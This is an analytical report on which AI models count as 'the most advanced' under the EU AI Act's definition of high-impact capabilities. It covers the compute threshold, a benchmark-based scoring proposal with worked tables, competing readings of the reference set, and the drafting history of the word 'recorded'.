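# Which AI models count as "the most advanced" under the EU AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities

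## What does the definition say, and what depends on it?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it covers AI systems, meaning finished products and services, with stricter rules for riskier uses. Chapter V covers large models, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Google's Gemini, on which other companies build their own products. The Council and the European Parliament added that chapter to the original 2021 proposal, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

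Chapter V has two tiers of duties. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must also keep technical documentation. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must do much more. Whether a model belongs in the upper tier ultimately depends on how it compares with "the most advanced" models, which the Act does not list.

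The European Commission, the EU's executive body, is solely responsible for enforcing Chapter V. Its AI Office carries out this work in practice, though legally, a reference to the Office means the Commission. The Court of Justice of the European Union ultimately decides what the Act means.

### The wording

The Act's definitions are in *Article 3*, which the European Commission reproduces online. Point 63 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many different downstream systems or applications. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

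The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute as a rough test of whether a model has "significant" generality. Compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. A model probably qualifies as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The test is indicative, not conclusive, so a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP.

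Article 3(9) also defines "placing on the market" as the first making available of a model on the Union market. Article 3(10) defines "making available" as supplying a model for distribution or use on that market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anybody pays. This includes access through a programming interface and free downloads. The rules apply wherever the provider is based, so an American or Chinese company that supplies a model in the EU has the same duties as a French company. It usually must also appoint an authorised representative in the Union before placing the model on the market, though some open-source models are exempt from this requirement.

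Under Article 3(64), a model's capabilities are high-impact if they "match or exceed" the ones "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The definition includes no number, benchmark or date.

The definition in Article 3(64) compares the model in question with a group of "most advanced" models. The Act has no name for this group, so this report calls it the *reference set*. Without knowing which models are in the reference set, nobody can apply the definition to a particular model, except by proxy.

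The phrase "the most advanced models" is used in two ways. In Article 3(64), it refers to the models against which others are compared. The Commission also uses it as a plain-language name for the upper tier. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, for instance, the Commission tells providers to notify it when they know they are developing one of "the most advanced models". The two groups can have different members, because a model can enter the upper tier on its training compute alone, even if it is nowhere near the best.

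### From capabilities to duties

Article 3(65) uses this definition to define systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning from the model into the products that other companies build on it. On this wording, a model without high-impact capabilities poses no systemic risk in the Act's sense, even if it causes serious harm.

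Article 51(1) turns the definition into a classification. The European Commission's *Article 51* has two alternative conditions:

- Under point (a), the model has high-impact capabilities, as shown by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", which include indicators and benchmarks.
- Under point (b), the Commission decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, and it has to consider the criteria in an annex (Annex XIII).

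Recital 111 gives examples of those criteria. (Recitals are explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law that help with interpretation but are not binding by themselves.) The examples, as reprinted in *Chapter V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of this part of the Act, include the size or quality of the training data, the number of users, and the model's autonomy and access to tools. The recital is also slightly looser than Article 3(65). It accepts significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, while the article ties systemic risk to those capabilities. That may be why point (b) mentions impact as well as capabilities.

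Classification brings four main extra duties, which the Commission lists in the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The provider has to:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and reduce systemic risks at Union level;
- track and report serious incidents;
- protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

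The provider must also notify the Commission, and it loses the exemptions that otherwise apply to free and open-source models. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them. It can demand information, or access to the model for its own evaluations. It can also require a provider to reduce risks, restrict a model's availability or withdraw it. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, so a large company can have a lot of money at stake in what "most advanced" means.

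### The compute presumption

In most cases nobody has to work out which models are the most advanced, because Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The threshold for this compute presumption is a hundred times the one used as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose.

Under recital 111, the total includes the main training run and all other computation meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The recital describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for capability at the time the Act entered into force, and calls for an "initial" threshold that the Commission should adjust as algorithms and hardware improve.

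The Act has a relative definition and an absolute proxy for it. The proxy is much easier to use, since a provider can estimate its compute before training starts, without knowing anything about its competitors' models. But the 10^25 threshold is fixed until the Commission changes it, while the best models keep improving. The threshold can include models that are mediocre by current standards and miss excellent models that were trained efficiently.

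People were already worried about the first kind of mismatch in the spring of 2026. The journalist Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the European Commission had not committed to one. The Commission's page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review".

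### Where the reference set matters in practice

Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and, through better data and algorithms, matches the most advanced models. The presumption in Article 51(2) does not apply, but that article does not exempt models below the compute threshold. If the model does match the most advanced models, it meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), and the European Commission takes the view in its guidelines that the duties start as soon as a model meets that condition.

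It is less clear whether the company has to tell anyone. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires notification within two weeks for any model that meets Article 51(1)(a), and does not mention compute. The duty is narrower under a footnote in the guidelines. Until the Commission adopts further measures, notification is triggered only by crossing 10^25 FLOP or by a sufficiently large modification of a model that already has high-impact capabilities. Together, these texts seem to require the company to assess and reduce risk but not to notify anyone, which is odd.

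In practice, a model like this would more likely enter the upper tier through designation by the Commission. In its FAQ, the Commission calls the first route the "compute threshold condition" and presents designation as the route for models below the threshold. But point (b) requires capabilities or an impact "equivalent to those set out in point (a)", so unless the Commission relies on impact alone, it must still compare the model with the most advanced ones.

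A provider above the line can attempt a rebuttal. Article 52(2) allows it to argue, in its notification, that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Taken literally, the article is about a model that has high-impact capabilities but still poses no systemic risk. The European Commission reads it more broadly and also accepts the argument that the model does not have such capabilities. The broader reading seems right, since a presumption that no provider could contest on the facts would be a fixed rule.

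That second argument depends on which models count as the most advanced. The provider bears the burden of proving that its model falls short of them. The Commission asks for benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished, and strongly advises providers to add details such as architecture, parameter count and training techniques. It then considers whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, taking into account how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. It does not list the models to compare with. A provider could compare its model with the two or three strongest in the world and show a wide gap, and the Commission could answer that the relevant group is larger and includes weaker models.

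The comparison is harder because it may involve a model that does not exist yet. A provider that plans a training run above 10^25 FLOP already knows that it will exceed the threshold, so notification can fall due before training begins.

Filing a rebuttal does not suspend the extra duties. If the Commission accepts the rebuttal, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision, but the provider has to notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. Safety measures do not support a rebuttal because, in the Commission's view, a model with good safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce.

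The reference set will also matter when the Commission changes the rules. Under Article 51(3), the Commission must amend the thresholds and add benchmarks and indicators when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". It does so through a delegated act, a binding measure that amends or supplements specified parts of a law. Parliament and the Council each have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three.

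To justify moving the compute threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the Commission would need some view of which models are at the state of the art and which have fallen behind. With a benchmark, that choice is even more explicit, because someone has to pick the score that counts. One way is to choose a single *reference model* and use its score as the threshold, so that any model scoring at least as high has high-impact capabilities. Under Recital 111, thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of generality, capability and systemic risk, but the recital does not name a reference model or a method for choosing one.

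### After the Digital Omnibus

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026. It mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and did not change the provisions discussed here. In Article 3, it rewrote the definition of "safety component" and added two definitions for smaller companies, but left points 63 to 65 unchanged (Council of the EU, 2026).

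In Chapter V, the Digital Omnibus amends only Article 56(6), on codes of practice (full text in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Articles 51 and 52 are unchanged in the consolidated version of 27 July 2026, and the figure in Article 51(2) is still 10^25. Article 97, which governs delegated acts, has new wording. The Commission's power under Article 51(3) lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

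### What the text leaves open

Anyone who wants to apply Article 3(64) to a real model has to settle six points that the Act does not settle:

- What does "recorded" require? It could mean a published benchmark score, a result in a developer's private files, or simply that the model has the capability.
- Does a model have to be released to belong to the reference set? A developer's strongest model may be one that only its own staff can use.
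- Does the model have to be on the EU market, or open to the general public there? Article 3(64) mentions neither.
- How many models are in the set? The plural "models" suggests more than one, but it fits three as well as thirty.
- At what date does one look? The Commission does not regard the level as fixed, and a model can be among the best when its training starts and ordinary a year later.
- Who decides? The provider has to judge its own model first and the Commission can disagree, on the basis of guidelines that do not bind the Court of Justice.

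## How does the choice of reference models change which models are caught?

Only one published method turns Article 3(64) into a number. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) score each model on a set of standard tests and compare the result with a reference model's score. They wrote the study as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. They leave the choice of reference model to the enforcing authority, which would have to weigh legal, policy and risk considerations.

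In their table of 33 models, nine have high-impact capabilities if the reference model is OpenAI's GPT-4o, but only two do if it is OpenAI's o1-preview.

### From test results to one score

The score comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose six:

- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects with ten possible answers each;
- GPQA-diamond, 198 graduate-level science questions;
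- MATH-level-5, the 1,324 hardest test problems in a collection from mathematics competitions, according to Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5*;
- HumanEval, a set of fairly simple programming tasks;
- SWE-bench Verified, 500 real software problems that the model has to fix, of which they would use 50;
- MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, in a shortened version.

Their worked example uses only the first four. They want benchmarks that are public, widely accepted and general, and that test skills the others do not. Running one should cost no more than about $1,000 and take a skilled person no more than three days. A benchmark also has to be unsaturated, meaning that the three most capable models do not all score within one percentage point of the maximum, where their scores would be too close to distinguish them.

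To combine the results, they use principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical technique that summarises several related measurements in fewer numbers. For example, if every pupil in a school sits four exams, pupils who do well in one tend to do well in the others, so a single number per pupil can capture most of the differences between them. The first principal component is the weighted combination of marks that spreads the pupils out the most. The second captures as much as possible of the remaining differences, such as whether pupils are better at maths or languages.

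With AI models, the first step is to put the benchmarks on a common scale. For each benchmark, one subtracts the average result of the 33 models and divides by a measure of how widely their results vary. PCA then supplies a weight for each benchmark, and the weighted sum is the model's score. Multiplying everything out gives a formula that works directly on the benchmark results. One writes each result as a fraction, multiplies it by a fixed number for that benchmark, adds up the four products and subtracts 5.25. For GPT-4o, the products are:

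| Benchmark | GPT-4o's result | Multiplier | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.735 | 2.60 | 1.91 |
| GPQA-diamond | 0.439 | 3.27 | 1.44 |
| MATH-level-5 | 0.476 | 2.30 | 1.09 |
| HumanEval | 0.902 | 1.98 | 1.79 |

They add up to 6.23, so GPT-4o's score is:

6.23 − 5.25 = 0.98

The study's table lists 0.993, and the small difference comes from rounding in the printed formula. A score of zero is the average of the 33 models, and a model with perfect results would score 4.90. The scale depends on the models in the table, so if a regulator added newer models and reran the analysis, every model's score would change.

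A single score also loses information. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret the first component as general capability, which seems reasonable, but it explains only 69% of the variation between the models. The next two components explain 18% and 6%.

### Nine models, six or two

The table below lists the ten highest-scoring models and two well-known ones that scored lower. The compute estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models.

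| Rank of 33 | Model | Score | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | o3-mini | 3.107 | likely below 10^25 |
| 2 | o1-preview | 2.792 | likely above 10^25 (estimate for o1) |
| 3 | o1-mini | 2.525 | likely below 10^25 |
| 4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.099 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 5 | DeepSeek-V3 | 1.827 | not listed as above 10^25 |
| 6 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.779 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 7 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.337 | not listed as above 10^25 |
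| 8 | Qwen2.5-72B | 1.108 | 7.9 × 10^24 |
| 9 | GPT-4o | 0.993 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| 10 | Mistral Large | 0.942 | 2.1 × 10^25 (estimate for Mistral Large 2) |
| 13 | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.523 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| 14 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.493 | 1.6 × 10^25 |

With GPT-4o as the reference model, nine models reach the threshold, including GPT-4o itself. Six reach it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the reference, and two with o1-preview.

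Hobbhahn and colleagues call their choice of GPT-4o arbitrary. They meant it to illustrate the situation in February 2025, and say that by July a more realistic choice would have been OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Neither is in the table, but o1-preview was an early version of o1. If o1-preview is used as a stand-in, updating the reference model by five months would cut the number of qualifying models in this table from nine to about two.

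The statistical method affects the number of models caught much less than the reference model does. PCA gives the four benchmarks almost equal weight, between 23% and 26% each, and a plain average of the four results produces the same counts of nine, six and two. The study includes a similar simplified version. A regulator could adopt it and lose very little, and providers would find it easier to follow.

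The number of models caught depends on whether a model can make up for a weakness in one area with a strength in another. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B does worse than GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro and HumanEval, and qualifies mainly because it is much better at maths, with 60.3% against 47.6%. Article 3(64) refers to models that match or exceed "the capabilities" of the most advanced ones, which could mean each capability separately. If a model had to match or exceed GPT-4o on all four benchmarks, only five of the nine would remain: GPT-4o itself, o3-mini, o1-preview, o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

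### A near miss

Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, falls 0.051 short of GPT-4o. In the formula, that gap equals about 1.6 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, or three more correct answers out of 198. A gap this small could easily be due to chance, since Epoch AI puts the standard error of a GPQA Diamond result at around 2.6 or 2.7 points for several models, including an earlier version of Mistral Large. In separate tests by Epoch AI, that earlier version and GPT-4o both got 49%.

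Hobbhahn and colleagues checked how stable their ranking is by adding random noise to the results and by removing benchmarks or models. Each time, they compared the new ranking with the old one using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of models keeps its order and −1 if every pair swaps. With noise of 2.5 percentage points (one standard deviation), tau was 0.966, meaning 9 of the 528 pairs swapped. With 5 points, tau was 0.913 and 23 pairs swapped. Removing any one benchmark gave values between 0.91 and 0.93, and removing two gave values between 0.80 and 0.88. Even when they used only three of the 33 models to calculate the weights, tau averaged 0.81.

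The study concludes that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, though it describes the analysis as preliminary. That conclusion seems right for the ranking as a whole, but a legal threshold depends on the few models close to it, and models with similar scores are the most likely to swap places. The study calls its noise levels big, but the smallest is about the size of Epoch AI's ordinary standard error on GPQA Diamond. Averaging three runs, as the study proposes, would reduce part of this error, but some would remain because the benchmark has only 198 questions.

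A regulator could deal with near misses by adding a margin of error around the line or by looking more closely at models near it. Otherwise, whether Mistral has to assess systemic risks could depend on three science questions.

### The compute threshold gives different answers

A benchmark test with GPT-4o as the reference model would catch Qwen2.5-72B but not Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, while the Act's compute presumption does the reverse. Qwen scores 1.108, above GPT-4o, and Llama scores 0.523, below it. Epoch AI puts Qwen's training compute at 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the Act's threshold, and Llama's at 3.8 × 10^25, almost five times as much and well over the threshold.

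Llama and Qwen are easier to compare than most pairs because Epoch AI didn't have to rely on benchmark results for their compute figures. For closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it estimated compute partly from those results, so comparing the estimates with benchmark scores is somewhat circular. Llama's compute can be calculated directly. Meta trained the model's 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 15.6 trillion tokens (pieces of text), and each parameter needs about six operations per token, which gives a total of 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI also treats Qwen's compute as known. To check its method, it estimated Qwen's compute from benchmark results alone and got 1.5 × 10^25, about twice the true figure, which means Qwen performs like a model trained with much more compute.

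Llama's low score depends on who ran the tests. It got 35.9% on GPQA-diamond in the study and 51% in Epoch AI's tests. With the higher figure, its score would rise to about 1.02, just over GPT-4o's 0.993. But Epoch AI also measured a higher result for GPT-4o, 49% compared with the study's 43.9%. Using Epoch AI's figures for both models raises the line to 1.16, which puts Llama below it again. A regulator would have to test the reference model and the other models in the same way, or the comparison could wrongly place a model above or below the line.

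The mismatch affects more than these two models. Of the nine models that reach GPT-4o's score, Epoch AI lists only four as above 10^25 FLOP, counting o1-preview with o1. It cannot rule out that another 22 models are also above that threshold, so the real number may be higher. The best model in the table, o3-mini, is probably below the threshold because it is small. Using o1-preview as the reference model would not fix the mismatch. Llama and Qwen would both fall short, but o3-mini would still have high-impact capabilities, probably without meeting the compute presumption.

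### Match the best member, or the weakest?

So far the comparison has been with one reference model, but Article 3(64) refers to "models" in the plural, so the reference set may have several members of differing capability. The *best-member reading* counts a model as having high-impact capabilities only if it matches the strongest model in the set. The *weakest-member reading* requires it to match only the least capable one.

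Suppose the reference set consists of the nine models from o3-mini down to GPT-4o. Its strongest member scores 3.107 and its weakest 0.993. Now add an imaginary model that scores 4.0, or alternatively add Mistral Large:

| Reference set | Listed models that qualify on the best-member reading | Listed models that qualify on the weakest-member reading |
|---|---|---|
| The nine models | 1 (line at 3.107) | 9 (line at 0.993) |
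| The nine plus an imaginary model scoring 4.0 | 0 (line at 4.0) | 9 (line at 0.993) |
| The nine plus Mistral Large | 1 (line at 3.107) | 10 (line at 0.942) |

Adding the imaginary model to the reference group raises the line so far on the best-member reading that no listed model qualifies any more. On the weakest-member reading, the same listed models qualify as before. Adding Mistral Large lowers the line on the weakest-member reading and changes nothing on the best-member reading.

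Counting more models as "the most advanced" therefore brings more models under the extra duties only if the added models are weak and the weakest-member reading applies. If the added models are strong and the best-member reading applies, the wider set frees some models from those duties. A provider that wanted to escape the duties would then have reason to argue that some very powerful model belongs in the set, perhaps one that its developer has not released.

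The weakest-member result also assumes that the set can grow. If the authority always kept the set at nine members, the imaginary model would replace GPT-4o, and the line would rise to Qwen's 1.108.

A score of 4.0 is no longer far-fetched, either. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 90.99% on MMLU-Pro and 95.45% on GPQA Diamond, according to *MMLU Pro* (2026) and *GPQA Diamond* (2026), two rankings by the model-testing company Vals AI. If it did only as well as o3-mini on the other two benchmarks, it would score about 4.35. This figure is rough because Vals AI includes five worked examples in its MMLU-Pro prompts and the study includes none.

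The weakest-member reading fits the Act better. On the best-member reading, o1-preview could be one of the most advanced models and still lack high-impact capabilities, because o3-mini scores higher. It would be strange for a model to fail a test defined by the group it belongs to. The plural "models" would also add very little to the definition, since only the top model would matter.

An even stricter test would require a model to match the best result any member achieved on each benchmark. In the study's table, o1-preview has the best results on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-diamond, and o3-mini has the best on MATH-level-5 and HumanEval. A model with all four results would score 3.32. No model in the table scores that high, so none would have high-impact capabilities, not even o1-preview or o3-mini, and the legislators can't have wanted that.

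Hobbhahn and colleagues also use the weakest-member reading, without arguing for it. They would draw the line between the least capable of the "most advanced" models and the most capable model outside the group. This makes the calculation easy once the group has been chosen, but their method offers no way to choose it.

The best argument against the weakest-member reading is that the weakest member may be much weaker than the rest. GPT-4o scores 0.993 and o3-mini 3.107, so a provider could fairly object that a model on GPT-4o's level does not match "the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models" in any ordinary sense. But this seems to be a reason to leave GPT-4o out of the group rather than to compare every model with o3-mini.

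### When the measurement is wrong

The study's table is a proof of concept, and some of its results are clearly wrong. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, ranks 31st of 33 with a score of −2.658. Hobbhahn and colleagues explain that it kept running out of tokens before it could submit an answer. They measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro at 49.9%, while Vals AI measured 83.18%.

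Other entries also look suspicious. QwQ-32B-Preview, another model that reasons at length, got 80.5% on HumanEval but only 2.7% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing at random among ten answers should give about 10%. It may have had the same problem. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, has 73.3% on MATH-level-5, slightly more than o1-preview. That score may be one of the few missing results that the researchers estimated statistically. They warn that they may have missed other special cases and that a real implementation would have to be much more rigorous.

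An error like the one with DeepSeek-R1 would matter even more in practice, because the study proposes to test models in stages to save money:

1. A model that gets less than 65% on MMLU-Pro is out, and nobody has to run the other tests.
2. The next hurdles are 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5.
3. Only models that get past these take the remaining tests and receive an overall score.

The percentages are only illustrative. In the study's table, the first stage would eliminate 19 of the 33 models, and all nine that meet the GPT-4o threshold would reach the third. Testing in stages is a sensible way to avoid expensive tests of weak models. But the first stage would also have eliminated DeepSeek-R1, and no later test would have corrected that mistake.

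Detailed test conditions prevent this, and the study specifies them for the question-and-answer benchmarks. Specifying them is harder for benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, where the model works as an agent and needs software that lets it run commands and edit files. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records that models did significantly better after a February 2026 upgrade to this software, the test environments and the token limits. A provider that tests its own model with an outdated setup could get a result that is too low without cheating.

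Some providers may also want a low result. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid providers to train on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and would rely on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to detect violations. If the regulator got a substantially better result with the same method, that result would take precedence. Hobbhahn and colleagues also expect reputation to help, since a poor benchmark result makes a model look bad to customers. Reputation probably does discourage a large drop, but a provider just above the threshold might only need to get a few more questions wrong, which customers wouldn't notice.

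### Reference models and benchmarks age

Because models improve quickly, Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks, thresholds and test instructions every six months. If the thresholds rise, some models that used to count as having high-impact capabilities will no longer do so.

It is reasonable to review the reference models every six months. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* shows that OpenAI's GPT-5 ranked first of 136 models when it came out in August 2025 and has since dropped to 71st of 242, tied with three others. If an authority had chosen GPT-5 as its reference model and not replaced it, dozens of models would now exceed the threshold.

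The benchmarks are also becoming outdated. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that tests meant to stay difficult for years now saturate within months. Vals AI has stopped running MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified on new models for this reason.

By the study's own test, though, none of the three benchmarks is saturated, because the top three models would all have to score at least 99%. According to Vals AI, the third-best scores in September 2026 were 91.50% on MMLU-Pro, 94.70% on GPQA Diamond and 96.20% on SWE-bench Verified (*SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra has since reached 96.3% in the *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* ranking by Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, but that is still below 99%. The best results on MATH-level-5 were about 98% by early 2026, so that benchmark was also just short of saturation. In May 2025, the study already described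 HumanEval as probably saturated, but the top three results in its own table were 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9%.

The one-point rule is too strict because many benchmarks contain errors that would keep even a perfect model from scoring 100%. For example, OpenAI reviewed 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because its model o3 did not solve them consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve those tasks fairly, the real maximum score would be around 84%.

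Yet the best models now score 96% or 97%. OpenAI explains results that look too good by saying that models have seen some of the tasks during training. Every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for certain tasks. The study allows for errors in a benchmark, since the regulator may lower the maximum score. With a maximum of 84%, SWE-bench Verified would have been saturated long ago.

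A benchmark can become useless for telling the best models apart even before it is formally saturated. The top three models on GPQA Diamond in Vals AI's ranking are 0.75 percentage points apart, which is one or two questions. The authority would need new and harder benchmarks, and its choice of benchmarks would affect which models look the most advanced. In Vals AI's rankings, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is first on GPQA Diamond but 29th on SWE-bench Verified, while DeepSeek V4 Pro is 17th on GPQA Diamond and second on SWE-bench Verified.

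## What does it mean for a capability to be "recorded"?

Hobbhahn and colleagues equate a model's capabilities with its test results, but Article 3(64) may not. It refers to the capabilities "recorded in" the most advanced models, and the Act does not specify who must record them or where.

A regulator has to know which recorded result the law refers to, because the choice can change whether a model qualifies. GPT-4o, for example, has two recorded results on GPQA-diamond, one from Hobbhahn and colleagues and a higher one from Epoch AI. Qwen2.5-72B reaches GPT-4o's overall score and qualifies if the lower result is used, but with the higher result it falls short unless it also does better in a retest.

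### From "present" to "recorded"

The EU definition closely resembles two older ones. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (2023) wrote one when they launched the Frontier Model Forum, their joint body for AI safety. The other is in the UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. By the end of that month, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) contained the EU wording.

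| Date | Source | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 26 July 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" |
| October 2023 | UK government | "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" |
| 28 November 2023 | Council of the EU | "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models |

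Read literally, the companies' definition meant that there were no frontier models, because no existing model can exceed the most advanced existing models. Yet the Forum was only open to organisations that already deployed frontier models. The British version fixes this by adding "match or". The EU version keeps those words, replaces "present" with "recorded", and drops "today's", which matters for the date of the comparison.

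The EU negotiators needed a definition quickly. In October 2023 Spain, which then chaired the Council, proposed stricter duties for "very capable foundation models", which it wanted to define by computing power. ("Foundation model" was the common name for what the Act now calls a general-purpose AI model.) In the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), an industry association and three AI companies agreed with Spain that no widely accepted definition existed. But they rejected the compute test because they thought that training compute had no bearing on a model's risk and that technical progress would force lawmakers to keep changing the threshold.

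The claim about risk goes too far. In *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, a research note from the same debate, Bas points to a strong correlation between training compute and performance. The complaint about constant updates is fair, though, and a definition by comparison avoids that problem because the point of comparison changes as the best models improve.

The negotiators did not agree on foundation models at their meeting on 24 October, according to the Council of the EU. By 7 November, the presidency was using the term "high-impact" in a proposal on how to supervise these models, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* reports that France and Germany wanted a single category of models under self-regulation, and that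 the Commission responded with two tiers. The Commission circulated a two-tier compromise on 19 November, nine days before the presidency's version, so "recorded" may have entered the text in the Commission's compromise.

If the EU drafters started from the British paper, the word changed within about five weeks. They probably did, since the two definitions share most of their words. Bas also cites the paper, so at least some people in the AI Act debate were reading it.

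The presidency did not explain the new word in its covering note. The same draft defines a model with systemic risk as one whose outputs "may not be known and understood" when it is developed and released. The drafters therefore knew that a model can have abilities nobody has noticed. They may have chosen "recorded" to exclude such abilities from the comparison, or they may simply have meant "observed".

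The next public draft, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), dated 6 December, does not strongly support either guess. It drops the phrase about unknown outputs but keeps the same definition of high-impact capabilities. It also lowers the compute presumption from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. In Bas's table of nine large models at the time, none was above 10^26 and only GPT-4 was above 10^25. So for about a week, the earlier draft had a definition that the best existing models would meet and a compute presumption that none of them would. The drafters changed the threshold but not the definition, which suggests that they did not have an exact list of models in mind when they wrote the definition.

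After the political deal in December, a press summary from the Council of the EU (2023) described high-impact models as having capabilities and performance "well above the average". This is a much looser standard. At least 14 of the 33 models in Hobbhahn and colleagues' table score above the average. But the definition does not include the phrase, and a press summary carries little weight against the text of a law.

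The Frontier Model Forum has since moved towards measurement too. Its *Our mission* now defines a frontier model as one that outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, "based on a range of conventional performance benchmarks or high-risk capability assessments". The Forum replaced the word "present" with this description of the evidence, whereas the EU replaced it only with the word "recorded".

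### The word in other languages

The AI Act exists in 24 official languages, and they don't all use an equivalent of "recorded" in Article 3(64):

| Language | Word | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|
| English | recorded | recorded |
| French | *enregistrées* | registered, recorded |
| Italian | *registrate* | registered, recorded |
| German | *festgestellten* | established, ascertained |
| Spanish | *mostradas* | shown |

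The Spanish word is the least demanding, because a model can show a capability to a single user who never writes it down. The German word implies that somebody has investigated and reached a finding. The French and Italian verbs are close to the English, and people use both for instrument readings as well as register entries. None of the five words means "published", and none means merely that the model has the capability.

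All language versions of the Act are equally authentic, so a court can't simply follow the English one. In *Stauder* (1969), a case about cheap butter for people on welfare, the German version of a Commission decision seemed to require a coupon bearing the buyer's name. Other versions only required a coupon that referred to the person concerned. The Court of Justice preferred the less burdensome meaning because it was enough to achieve the decision's aim. In *Bouchereau* (1977), the Court held that when language versions differ, courts must interpret the provision by the purpose and general scheme of the rules it belongs to.

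A provider might cite *Stauder* and ask for the least burdensome language version of Article 3(64), but it is not obvious which version that is. A stricter word for "recorded" means that fewer results count towards the threshold for high-impact capabilities. If the excluded results are high ones, the threshold falls and more models get the extra duties. The version with the strictest word could therefore be the most burdensome for providers just below the leaders.

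The Act's purposes don't settle what counts as "recorded" either. The recitals in the Council of the EU's French text of the Act mention both a high level of protection and legal certainty for operators. Protection is a reason to use all existing evidence, including results that only a developer has, while legal certainty favors using only results that other companies can look up.

Still, the saved result of a proper test satisfies all five words, because the model has shown the capability, the tester has established it, and there is a record. A court that wanted a uniform meaning would probably start with this kind of evidence.

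### What a model can do and what a test finds

Even the people who train language models usually don't know exactly what those models can and can't do, as the computer scientist Holger Hoos told journalists in the Science Media Center's *Sind Sprachmodelle ein Weg zu genereller künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025). So a capability can be "present" in a model without being "recorded".

The British discussion paper gives several reasons for this. Users and researchers often discover abilities that pre-release tests missed. Sometimes a better prompt is enough, since models do much better at maths and logic when told to think step by step. Tools such as a web browser or a calculator also help, as does a scaffold, which is software that lets the model plan and carry out a task in stages. A little extra training on good data can improve a model a lot in one field. All of this costs very little compared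 with the original training, so many people with access to the model can do it.

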